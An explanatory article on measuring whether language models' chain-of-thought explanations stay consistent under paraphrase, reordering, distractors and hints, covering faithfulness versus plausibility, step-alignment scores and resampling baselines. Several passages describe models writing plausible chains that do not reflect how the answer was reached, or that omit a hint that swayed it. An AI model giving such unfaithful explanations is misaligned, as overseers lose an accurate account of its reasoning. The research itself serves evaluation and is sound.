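# Robustness of chain-of-thought explanations to small changes in prompt wording, examples and ordering

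## Chains of thought, prompts and what it means for an explanation to stay the same

The robustness of a chain-of-thought explanation is the degree to which the reasoning that a language model writes out stays the same when someone changes its input in a way that should make no difference. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that continues text by computing piece by piece what is likely to come next. Many models write a series of steps before they answer a question. In Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), a lay explainer from a Canadian AI institute, Alona Fyshe compares these steps to what a tutor might say to a student. If the steps change when the user swaps one verb for a synonym, it is unclear which version, if either, explains why the model answered as it did. Many experiments bear on this only indirectly, because they record whether the answer changes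 but not whether the steps do.

### Prompts, demonstrations and temperature

A prompt is the text a person gives to a model. The example from here on is a question from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that named the technique. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have? The answer is 9.

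A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, perhaps with an instruction. A few-shot prompt puts some worked examples, or demonstrations, before the question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) established these terms, along with "one-shot" for a single demonstration. The demonstrations are part of the text the model continues, and they do not retrain it.

Wei and colleagues gave a model a demonstration in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, then asked it a question about apples. When the demonstration gave only Roger's total, 11, the model answered 27. When the demonstration also spelled out the steps (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model wrote out its own intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9), and answered 9.

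A model can produce a chain of thought without demonstrations. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. This raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. They ran the model twice, first to produce the reasoning and then to produce the answer. In the second run, the model received the question and its reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which it completed. The chain of thought was therefore part of the input from which the model computed its answer. The position of the reasoning seems to matter, since accuracy was about the same as with no steps when Wei and colleagues had a model write its steps after the answer.

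The same prompt can also yield different text on different runs. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software draws one at random. A setting called the sampling temperature, T, changes the odds. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that three words could open the reply to the apple question, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 1 these values stay the same. At 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely word always wins, which is called greedy decoding. Kojima and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so they could describe their zero-shot results as deterministic.

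At any higher temperature, one run may begin with the lunch and another with the purchase, and the two chains then diverge even though the prompt is the same. To attribute a difference to an edit, an experimenter has to know the resampling baseline, which is how much the answers or explanations differ between runs of the same prompt.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without being asked for steps because its developers trained it to do so. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this training in unusual detail. The first version of the model, R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question, and fixed rules awarded points for a correct final answer and for placing the reasoning and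 the answer between prescribed markers, but not for the content of the reasoning. On the apple question, a correctly formatted attempt that ended in 9 would have earned full marks whether its steps subtracted the 20 first, added the 6 first or were irrelevant to the problem.

The training raised accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the chains grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The chains were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final R1, DeepSeek-AI therefore added examples of readable, conversational reasoning and a reward for the share of words in the intended language. Both additions make the chains easier to read, but neither checks whether a chain describes the computation that led to the answer.

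### Correct, plausible, faithful, stable

Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but said that fully explaining the computations behind an answer remained an open question. Much of the later dispute comes from treating several virtues of an explanation as one.

An explanation is correct if its steps are true and lead validly to the right answer. It is plausible if it convinces a reader. It is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer, whatever the quality of that process. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on separating plausibility from faithfulness and argued that human judges can assess only plausibility, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. An explanation is stable if it keeps its content and the order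 of its steps under a meaning-preserving change, which is an edit that doesn't alter the correct answer or the valid reasons for it. The more common term in the literature is "consistency", which *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) uses for explanations that agree across similar examples.

Faithfulness is the hardest of these to observe. One common test is to alter a written step and see how the model continues. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The experimenter changes the written step to say that she buys 7. The model may carry the error forward and conclude that she has 12, notice the mismatch with the question and correct it, or conclude that she has 8 as if the altered step were not there. The last outcome suggests that the answer did not depend on that step.

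Each property can hold when the other three fail, as some invented replies to the cafeteria question show. In the first, a model has memorized the answer 9 from its training data. It writes valid arithmetic in a mix of two languages that the user cannot follow, and it gives different valid steps when a word in the question is replaced with a synonym. The steps are correct, but they are neither plausible to that user nor stable, and they had no part in producing the 9. In the second, a model writes a fluent paragraph in which 4 apples remain after lunch and 6 more make 10, and a hurried reader accepts it. The model in fact copied the 10 from the last demonstration, and it gives a different fluent explanation when the question is reworded, so plausibility is the only one of the four properties that the paragraph has.

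A faithful explanation can still be wrong, unconvincing and unstable. Suppose a model adds up every number in the question and writes 23 + 20 + 6 = 49. This accurately reports what the model did, but the answer is wrong and the reasoning is unconvincing. If the model switches to another bad rule whenever the verb changes, a faithful explanation has to change too. An explanation can also be stable without being faithful or convincing. For example, a model could attach the line "apples are a fruit, so the answer is 9" to every version of the question, even though the line neither supports the answer nor describes how the model found it.

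Several of these gaps also have less contrived examples. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA, a Google model, had reached the right answer, and found two that had done so by coincidence, through faulty steps. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed to systems in which a separate component, trained on human-written explanations, produces the text. Such training rewards plausibility but doesn't ensure faithfulness. They worried that a judge might mistake a convincing explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's actual reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) extends this worry to language models, arguing that demand for user-friendly interfaces favours plausible explanations, possibly at the expense of faithful ones.

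Faithful explanations can be unstable even when the model is not a language model. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree, which classifies inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests. Two inputs are identical except for one feature, which is 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other, and the first test sends them down different branches. The tree may then use quite different features for each, so accurate explanations of the two decisions should differ. This makes it difficult to treat instability as a sign of unfaithfulness.

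### Changes that should not matter

Whether an edit preserves what matters depends on the problem as well as the wording. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, rated edits from 0 to 3 by how far they interfere with the original line of reasoning and shift support to another answer. In the apple question, replacing "uses 20 to make lunch" with "puts 20 into lunch" has strength 0. "Uses about 20" might count as 1. "Uses some" has strength 2 because it removes the support for 9 without supporting another answer, and "uses 10" has strength 3 if 19 is among the options.

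The difference in meaning between the old and new text is a poor guide to this. Le and colleagues compared several automatic measures with a human annotator's ratings of 96 edited questions. A standard measure of semantic distance had almost no correlation with the ratings (−0.10), while the scores of a language model given the question, the original reasoning and the rating criteria correlated at 0.89. The sample is small and the ratings come mainly from one person, though a second annotator agreed closely on a subset. The result still makes sense, because an edit can change a word's meaning without affecting the reasoning, while changing a single digit can change the answer.

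Researchers have examined five main kinds of edit:

- Wording: a paraphrase of the question or the instruction, such as the new verb in the lunch sentence.
- Demonstrations: other worked examples in place of Roger's tennis balls, or the same examples in another order. Wei and colleagues already ran some checks of this kind on accuracy.
- Order within the question: the purchase of 6 apples comes first in the text, with the sequence of events still clear, or the options of a multiple-choice question trade places.
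- Distractors: an added sentence with no bearing on the answer, for instance that the cafeteria has 12 chairs.
- Hints: added content that points to a particular answer without being a valid reason for it, for instance that a teacher thinks the answer is 27.

A hint differs slightly from the other prompt changes because the experimenter usually hopes it will change the answer, and then checks whether the chain of thought mentions it.

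### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a model answers the apple question with the steps 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. The user then changes "uses 20 to make lunch" to "puts 20 into lunch" and asks again. The second reply can relate to the first in four ways.

| | Explanation stays the same | Explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer stays the same** | 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. Answer: 9 | 23 + 6 = 29, then 29 − 20 = 9. Answer: 9 |
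| **Answer changes** | 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. Answer: 27 | 23 + 20 = 43, then 43 + 6 = 49. Answer: 49 |

Answer consistency is agreement between the final answers, and explanation consistency is agreement between the chains of thought in content and order. A study that reports only the flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes, measures answer consistency (the rows of the table) but not explanation consistency (the columns).

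The top-right cell is common in current models, at least when the prompt is heavily edited. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the same problems in seven languages, and compared the chains of thought only where both answers were correct. The averages for shared step content were between 0.50 and 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Translation changes a prompt more than replacing a word with a synonym does, and chains for two English paraphrases agreed more closely than chains across languages. In the bottom-left cell, the steps no longer lead to the answer beneath them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) documents a mismatch of this sort, in which chains of thought did not fully support the option the model selected.

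### Where the demand for stable explanations came from

The demand that similar inputs receive similar explanations is older than chain-of-thought prompting. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argued for it in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, which dealt with classifiers and with tools such as LIME and SHAP that explain a classifier's output by giving each input feature a weight. These explanations are lists of numbers, so the researchers could measure instability directly. For an input x with explanation f(x), they searched nearby inputs x′ for the largest value of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, the change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. In one test, they made a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog. The classifier predicted the same breed with almost the same probability (0.7308 and 0.7307), but the explanation looked very different.

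They also asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not, and answered that it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see every erratic influence, while someone trying to understand the phenomenon being modeled needs the influences that persist. Their explanation tools were separate from the classifier, so an unstable explanation could result from a flaw in the tool. A chain of thought comes from the model itself, so its instability can't be blamed on a separate tool, but it is still unclear what that instability means.

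Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, extended the question to models that write their explanations in words. They imagined a system that says a picture shows an animal "because there is a dog in the image", then says the same picture does not show a husky, giving as its reason that there is no dog. They tested a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another and gave a reason. For each reason, they wrote statements that contradicted it, and they trained a second network to propose new inputs that might lead the model to produce one of those statements. The model explained for one input that snowboarding is done outside, and for another that it is not.

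Starting from 9,824 test items, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs. After the researchers removed duplicates and allowed for unrealistic inputs, about 443 remained, which they reported as a success rate of roughly 4.5%. They found no contradictions when they looked by hand, so the figure describes what a targeted search can expose, and ordinary use may well turn up fewer. The new inputs did not have to be paraphrases of the old ones. A contradiction also did not prove that either explanation was unfaithful, since a model might really detect a dog under one question and miss it under another.

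Both studies used systems that are now outdated, but the second had a practical problem that chains of thought make worse. Camburu and colleagues counted a contradiction only when the model's new explanation exactly matched one of their prepared statements. That was workable because the explanations in their data largely followed a few templates, whereas two chains of thought for the apple question can make the same argument without sharing a sentence.

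## Measuring agreement between two explanations

Two replies to the apple question agree on the answer if both end in 9, and a few lines of code can check that. The check is less reliable when the answer is a phrase rather than a number or a letter. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of their apparent prompt sensitivity to scoring rules that missed correct answers when they were worded differently, such as with synonyms.

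Chains of thought are much harder to compare. One chain can word the same steps differently from another, split them into smaller steps, leave one out, take them in a different order or solve the problem by another method. A useful measure should ignore differences in wording, but whether it should also ignore order depends on the reader. Someone checking the arithmetic may not care whether a chain adds the 6 before it subtracts the 20, while someone who wants to know how the model approached the problem might.

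### Word overlap and whole-text similarity

The simplest measure is the share of words that two texts have in common. Suppose one chain contains the step "Lunch uses 20 of the 23 apples and leaves 3", and another makes the same point with "23 minus 20 is 3, so 3 remain". Of the 14 distinct words and numbers in the two sentences, only the three numbers appear in both, so the overlap is 3/14, or 0.21. The sentence "Lunch leaves 20 of the 23 apples and uses 3" reverses the facts, but its overlap with the original is 1 because it contains the same words. Comparing runs of several words would detect the reversal, but it would also lower the paraphrase's score further.

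Embeddings handle paraphrase better. An encoder is a model trained to turn texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Sun and colleagues, whose seven-language comparison appeared in the previous section, call the cosine between two complete chains H, for holistic similarity. They computed it with BGE-M3, an encoder that accepts about 8,000 tokens at once, enough for their longest chains.

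Embedding similarity takes little compute and works across languages, but it reduces a whole argument to a single vector. Two chains on the same subject will have similar embeddings almost regardless of their reasoning, and the score doesn't show where they diverge.

### Aligning the steps

Sun and colleagues compared two chains step by step to find where they differ. They told every model to start each step with an English header ("Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on), even when the reasoning was in Hindi or Arabic. A simple program, rather than a language model, then split the text at these headers and divided each step into sentences.

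The next stage compares sentences by the cosine of their embeddings, using a different encoder, LaBSE. Raw cosines are awkward to read because unrelated sentences do not score zero, and their typical score varies with the pair of languages. On one benchmark it ranged from 0.16 to 0.38. The researchers therefore estimated two reference points for each pair of languages. The floor is the average cosine between sentences from chains about different questions. The ceiling is a high value (the 90th percentile) among the cosines between sentences and their own machine translations. The calibrated similarity is

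(raw cosine − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. With a floor of 0.20 and a ceiling of 0.95, for instance, a raw cosine of 0.60 becomes 0.40/0.75, or 0.53.

The program uses these sentence scores to score each pair of steps. For each sentence in one step, it finds the best match in the other step, then averages the scores of these matches. It does the same in the opposite direction and combines the two averages, P and R, into an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either average is low. To calculate the structural similarity S, the program repeats this procedure with steps in place of sentences.

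Suppose that one chain for the apple question subtracts the 20, adds the 6 and then recounts as a check, while another only subtracts and adds. The step scores might be:

| | Subtract the 20 | Add the 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Subtract the 20** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Add the 6** | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Recount as a check** | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The highest values in the rows are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.70. This average measures how well the shorter chain covers the longer one, and the recount lowers it because nothing in the shorter chain closely matches that step. The highest values in the columns are 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.85. S is then 2 × 0.70 × 0.85 / (0.70 + 0.85), or about 0.77.

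If the shorter chain added before it subtracted, the two columns would trade places, but the maxima, and therefore S, would stay the same. A separate score, τ (tau), measures order. It adapts Kendall's tau, a standard statistic that checks whether each pair of items in one list comes in the same order in another. Steps rarely match one to one, so Sun and colleagues let each step match several others with different weights. To get the weights, they cube every entry in the matrix, which favours strong matches, and then divide each row by its total. The row for "add the 6" becomes 0.015 and 0.985, and the row for the recount becomes 0.30 and 0.70. For each pair of steps in one chain, the weights give the probability that their matches in the other chain come in the same order, in the opposite order, or at the same step. The average probability of the same order minus the average probability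 of the opposite order gives one score. Repeating the calculation from the other chain gives a second, and τ is the mean of the two, ranging from −1 to 1.

In the example, the score from the longer chain to the shorter is 0.47, because the addition and the recount mostly match the same step. The score in the other direction is 0.92. τ is about 0.70, and it would be −0.70 if the columns were swapped.

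### What each score registers

Sun and colleagues checked the three scores on a case where they knew the right outcome. They took an English chain of thought about whether Aristotle could have used a laptop, paired it with a direct Chinese translation, and altered the translation in controlled ways.

| Chinese version | S | τ | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Same steps in reverse order | 0.86 | −0.96 | 0.83 |
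| Some steps merged | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| One step left out | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| General claims in place of dates | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Chain about an unrelated subject | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

H barely changes when the argument is reversed or a step is deleted. S and τ do better, but both need careful interpretation. Merging steps lowers S slightly more than deleting one does, even though merging loses no content, so a low S alone doesn't show that content is missing. The unrelated chain still gets a τ of 0.50, so τ is not very informative when S is low. Even a direct translation only reaches an S of 0.83, so an S of 0.6 is closer to full agreement than it looks.

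S also depends on sentence embeddings, which can place a statement close to its opposite when the two share a subject and most of their words. *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (2025) instead scores steps with an inference model, which classifies whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The paper's score measures how closely a model's chain resembles a reference chain that people preferred, so two chains from the same model could both score well while differing from each other.

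### Same correct answer, different steps

The main experiment used three benchmarks: MMLU-ProX (academic multiple-choice questions), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several pieces of everyday knowledge) and SciBench (quantitative science problems). Sun and colleagues gave each of the six models 500 problems from each benchmark in all seven languages. They kept a pair of chains only if both answers were correct and a separate model had judged the reasoning valid.

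Across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, average H ranged from 0.770 to 0.857, average S from 0.502 to 0.629, and average τ from 0.307 to 0.470. On the question of whether it is safe to wear sandals in snow, for example, the English and Spanish chains both answered no. The English chain went through the properties of sandals, the conditions that snow implies, the risks, and whether thick socks would help. The Spanish chain started from the risks and compared sandals with winter boots. The two chains had an H of 0.875, but their S was 0.338 and their τ was close to zero.

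H and S come from different encoders and only S is calibrated, so the gap between them is not strictly a distance. When the researchers replaced LaBSE with a smaller encoder in a check on Claude Opus 4.6, the average gap shrank from 0.207 to 0.125. Rankings are safer to compare. Among the quarter of chain pairs with the highest H, between 52.1% and 67.3% were outside the top quarter for S. The figure would be 75% if the two rankings were unrelated, so H gives some information about whether the steps agree, but not much. The result was similar with the other encoders (50.1% to 65.5%).

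The last step, which states the conclusion, usually matched least well, even though both chains had reached the same conclusion. The difference was small (0.042 below the middle steps on average), but unequal numbers of steps did not cause it, since it grew when both chains had the same number.

S appears to capture some of the differences in reasoning that readers notice. Bilingual volunteers, who did not see any scores, rated 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs from Claude Opus 4.6 as having the same, partially different or substantially different reasoning. The rank correlation between their ratings and S was 0.37 for Chinese and 0.44 for Spanish. For H it was −0.07 and 0.03. When S was low, the volunteers mostly pointed to missing content, differently divided steps or a different order, and seldom to wording. They agreed with one another only moderately, and the samples are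 small and come from one model. Still, the contrast between S and H appeared in both languages with different volunteers, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

A low S does not mean that something is wrong with either chain. Sun and colleagues examined 11,401 pairs in which both chains gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 225 of them. Reviewing the quarter of pairs with the lowest S would catch 44% of these errors, compared with 29% for the quarter with the lowest H and 25% for a random quarter. However, shared errors occur on hard questions, where even correct chains differ more. When the wrong pairs were compared with correct pairs of similar difficulty, the difference in S was too small to distinguish from zero. A high S does not guarantee a correct answer either. Claude Opus 4.6 answered no in all seven languages when asked whether the British Foreign and Commonwealth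 Office was a European political agency. Its chains agreed unusually well (an average S of 0.756), but the answer in the key was yes.

### Two English versions of one question

To see what rewording does without translation, Sun and colleagues ran a smaller control in English with two of the models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote each question using as little of the original wording as possible while keeping its meaning. The same filtering as before left 337 comparisons across the three benchmarks.

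S averaged 0.090 higher for two English chains than for an English chain and its counterparts in other languages, and the difference was positive in 272 of the 337 cases. Calibration may favour same-language pairs, but by 0.024 at most, too little to explain the result. Across the six combinations of model and benchmark, average S between the English chains ranged from 0.59 to 0.70, and average H was 0.90 or higher.

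The two rankings still differed, with 41% to 60% of the pairs in the top quarter for H falling outside the top quarter for S. A study that tested robustness to paraphrase using only whole-text similarity would therefore report near-perfect agreement for many pairs of chains whose steps match less well than those of other pairs. These percentages are rough because each comes from only 41 to 68 questions, with one paraphrase per question. The prompts also differed in more than wording, because the paraphrased version included an extra instruction to write in English, to match the instruction in the translated prompts.

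### A language model as judge

Another option is to show both chains to a language model and ask whether they reason in the same way. This needs no step headers or calibration, and a capable model should recognize that "23 minus 20 is 3" and "lunch leaves 3" are the same step. *Flaw or Artifact?* gives some support for using a model as the judge, at least for answers. It found that scores varied much less between prompts when a model judged the answers than when a rigid rule did.

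The same tolerance for wording may be a weakness when the reasoning differs. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 the rubric that their volunteers had used and asked it to rate the first round of English–Chinese pairs. Its ratings correlated with the volunteers' at 0.24, compared with 0.42 for S. It matched the volunteers' majority rating in 42% of cases and was within one category of it in 96%, but it never chose "substantially different". In one multiple-choice question, for example, one chain ruled out each wrong option in turn and the other went straight to the right one. The volunteers considered these chains substantially different, while GPT-5.6 rated them the same.

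With only 60 pairs, the uncertainty ranges for S and the judge overlap, so S is not clearly better, and another model or rubric might improve on these results. The direction of the judge's error is still a concern, because a judge that avoids the lowest category will make explanations look more stable than readers would find them.

Judges can also vary from run to run. *AllSummedUp* (2025), a French comparison of metrics for text summaries, notes growing concern about how reproducible the metrics' scores are. *CLEV* (2025) used a GPT model to judge whether free-form answers were correct, and repeated the evaluation five times for 100 answers without changing the prompt. The verdicts were identical every time, but the judge's explanations often cited different facts for the same verdict.

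### The resampling baseline

The resampling baseline, the disagreement between runs of an identical prompt, can be large. Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Two runs both give A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both give B with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they disagree in the remaining 32% of cases. An experimenter who ran the original prompt once and a paraphrase once would see the answer flip 32% of the time even if the paraphrase had no effect.

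If the model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, the baseline is 1 − Σpᵢ². If an edit changes the probabilities to qᵢ, the disagreement between the original and edited prompts is 1 − Σpᵢqᵢ. Subtracting the baseline from this disagreement can mislead. Suppose the edit makes the model more confident, raising the probability of answer A from 0.8 to 0.95. The disagreement between the two prompts is then 1 − (0.76 + 0.01), or 23%, which is below the 32% baseline even though the edit changed the answer probabilities.

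Rerunning the edited prompt as well fixes this. The edited prompt's own baseline is 9.5%, and the two baselines average about 21%. The disagreement of 23% is above that average, as it must be whenever the two prompts' probabilities differ, because the excess equals ½Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)².

Explanations allow a similar comparison, with S in place of matching answers. An experimenter would calculate the average S among chains from the original prompt, among chains from the edited prompt, and between the two groups. If agreement is no lower between the groups than within them, there is no sign that the edit changed the explanations.

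The baseline also differs from one question to the next. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cut off a chain partway through and let the model finish it again. The second answer matched the first more often when the first was correct. A test set therefore probably mixes questions the model answers consistently with questions where its answer varies between runs. If the model always gives the same answer to 60 questions out of 100 and splits 80 to 20 between two answers on the other 40, the average baseline is 12.8%, and a flip rate of 13% would be no evidence of sensitivity to the edit.

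Estimating these probabilities takes many runs. If an answer's true probability is 0.8, its observed share will typically be off by about 13 percentage points with ten runs and about 3.5 with 128. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, used 128 continuations to estimate how likely a model was to reach the right answer from a given point in its chain. They chose competition mathematics partly because current models' chains for the same question still vary widely, and only some succeed.

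### What greedy decoding removes and what it leaves

The English control had no resampling baseline, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They used greedy decoding (temperature 0), which removes random sampling and might seem to make a baseline unnecessary.

Some variation remains even so. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, point to the hardware as a cause. Graphics processors split a calculation into parts that run in parallel, and they handle several users' requests together, which can change the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round at each step, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference may change which one ranks first, and so change the text that follows.

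Greedy decoding can also make a tiny effect look like a complete change. Suppose a chain for the apple question starts with the lunch with probability 0.51 and with the purchase with probability 0.49, and a synonym in the prompt reverses these probabilities. At temperature 0, the edit changes the opening every time. At temperature 1, two runs would start differently about 50% of the time whether they used the same prompt or one of each, so the edit has made practically no difference. Greedy decoding can hide a large effect too. If an edit lowers the probability of an opening from 0.95 to 0.55, greedy decoding still produces the same opening.

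The S values of 0.59 to 0.70 for two English prompts therefore probably reflect the change in the prompt, since hardware effects alone are unlikely to produce them. But these values aren't enough to determine whether the edit led the model to reasoning it would otherwise rarely produce or switched it between two common lines of reasoning. Finding out would require running each prompt many times at a higher temperature.

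### Separating reruns from edits

Some recent work does make this separation, though for outputs other than explanations. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) studied the advice two Llama 3.1 models gave patients in 100 short medical cases, using three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. Edits to the cases swapped or removed the patient's gender, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or made the language more colourful.

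The researchers ran each prompt ten times at temperature 0.7. They pooled the ten answers to the original prompt with the ten to the edited version, shuffled them into two new groups, and repeated this 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the real one. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the answers changed more than reruns could explain.

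Yang and colleagues also paraphrased each case, trying to change as many tokens as the edit had, and tested whether the edit had a larger effect than the paraphrase. They could show that it did for only 2 of the 14 combinations. In a separate test with DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers and paraphrasing changed 14.1%. The drop from 14 combinations to 2 may be partly statistical, because the paraphrase test was also more demanding in other ways. Paraphrasing a medical case may also alter its meaning slightly.

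The right baseline depends on the research question. For a study of paraphrase itself, the natural baseline is reruns of the identical prompt. A researcher who claims that a model responds to a patient's gender, or to a hint, also needs to show that an equally large edit without that content has a smaller effect.

The size of the baseline also depends on which feature of the text a researcher measures. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. Differences between runs of the same prompt accounted for 10.6% of the variation in the ideas' originality and 33.7% of the variation in their number, while the choice of prompt accounted for 36.4% and 4.2%, respectively. Some of the prompts were much more than rewordings (one gave the model a creative persona), so these shares do not carry over to small edits. But they make it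 unwise to use one measure's baseline for another. The *CLEV* judge's verdicts never changed but its reasons often did, so its resampling baseline would be zero for answers and considerably higher for explanations.

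## Rewording the question

People with the same question seldom word it the same way, so paraphrasing is the edit that most resembles ordinary use. Researchers need hundreds or thousands of paraphrases and usually have a language model write them. If that model accidentally changes a question's meaning, the tested model is right to answer differently, but the different answer will lower its robustness score.

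### Making and checking a paraphrase

A program can check that a reworded question keeps the same numbers, but this catches only some errors. Suppose the apple question becomes "The cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and then bought 6 more than it had used." All three numbers are still there, but the cafeteria now buys 26 apples and ends up with 29. A version with "half a dozen" instead of 6 would fail the check even though the answer is still 9. A person or another model therefore has to read both versions and decide whether they ask the same thing.

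*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to paraphrase test questions in three ways: by changing the vocabulary, by changing the sentence structure, and with no restrictions. Three AI experts rated the results from 1 to 5, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers had mixed in some deliberately poor paraphrases to make sure the raters would use the bottom of the scale. GPT-4o also rated the paraphrases and matched the experts' rounded average 83% of the time, but it was rating its own paraphrases. Le and colleagues, whose strength scale appeared in the first section, avoided this problem by having GPT-4o mini write their edits and Gemini 3 Flash judge them.

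Romanou and colleagues count an edit as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. They took particular care to check edits that introduced typos or that deleted, merged or split words. A GPT-5 judge found only 5 failures in 2,400 edited questions, typically where the edit had damaged a phrase such as "greater than". They also report an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between the embeddings of original and edited questions. This adds little support, because embedding distance had almost no relation to an edit's effect on the reasoning in Le and colleagues' data. The faulty apple paraphrase would probably have a high cosine similarity too.

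Edits that preserve the correct answer are enough for studying a model's answers, but they can still change what a good explanation should say. One of Le and colleagues' questions compares the masses of a litre of feathers and a litre of iron nails, and the edited version has two litres of nails. The feathers still have less mass, so the edit received a strength of 0. However, the model's original chain of thought included the step that both samples have the same volume, which is false in the edited version.

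### Rating the strength of an edit

The strength scale applies both to edits of the question and to edits of a chain of thought that the model has already written.

| Strength | Effect on the original reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not interfere with it | Question: one litre of nails becomes two |
| 1 | Might interfere, but leaves the support for the answer in place | Chain: bacon becomes a vegetable, and the last step keeps the letter of its answer but gives the wording of another option |
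| 2 | Weakens, removes or reverses support for the answer without clearly supporting another option | Question: a student mixes 25 grams of salt into 500 grams of water instead of 1,000, and the new total, 525, is not among the options |
| 3 | Clearly shifts support to another option | Chain: a red giant star has gained hydrogen and become hotter, instead of running out of hydrogen and cooling |

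The judge model received the question, the original chain, the edited text, the criteria and one worked example for each level. Its ratings tracked the main human annotator's as closely for edited chains as for edited questions (see the first section). Embedding distance was again almost unrelated to the ratings (−0.06).

Le and colleagues also tried surprisal, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model (here GPT-2). The change in surprisal correlated with the ratings at 0.07 for questions and −0.28 for chains. The negative value seems to come from paraphrases of whole chains, which replace many words without changing the reasoning. The judge also errs in the middle of the scale, where it sometimes rates an edit of strength 2 as a 3.

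With a strength for every edit, the researchers could calculate a separate flip rate for each level:

FR(s) = Σᵢ 1[sᵢ = s and yᵢ ≠ yᵢ′] / Σᵢ 1[sᵢ = s]

Here sᵢ is the strength of edit i, yᵢ and yᵢ′ are the model's answers before and after it, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If 50 edits have strength 0 and the answer changes after 10 of them, FR(0) is 20%. A model that responds only to changes that matter would have an FR(0) near zero and a high FR(3), so Le and colleagues use FR(3) − FR(0) as an overall score.

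### Flips after edits of strength 0

They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They took 230 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA cover science, a third covers sports, and the fourth is StrategyQA, which also appeared in the previous section.

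Question edits of strength 0 often changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, while chain edits of strength 0 almost never changed it. With Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, the strongest edits (strength 3) changed 84% of answers when applied to the question and 29% when applied to the chain. These flip rates were 68.5 and 24.7 points higher than at strength 0, so the rates at strength 0 were roughly 15% and 4%. In the nails example, a model that had correctly identified the feathers as the lighter sample called them heavier once there were two litres of nails.

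One exception was Llama-3.2-3B on the sports questions, where FR(3) − FR(0) was only 12.6 points for question edits, compared with 96.0 for chain edits. Le and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized some of these questions in training, in which case it could repeat the original answer regardless of the edit.

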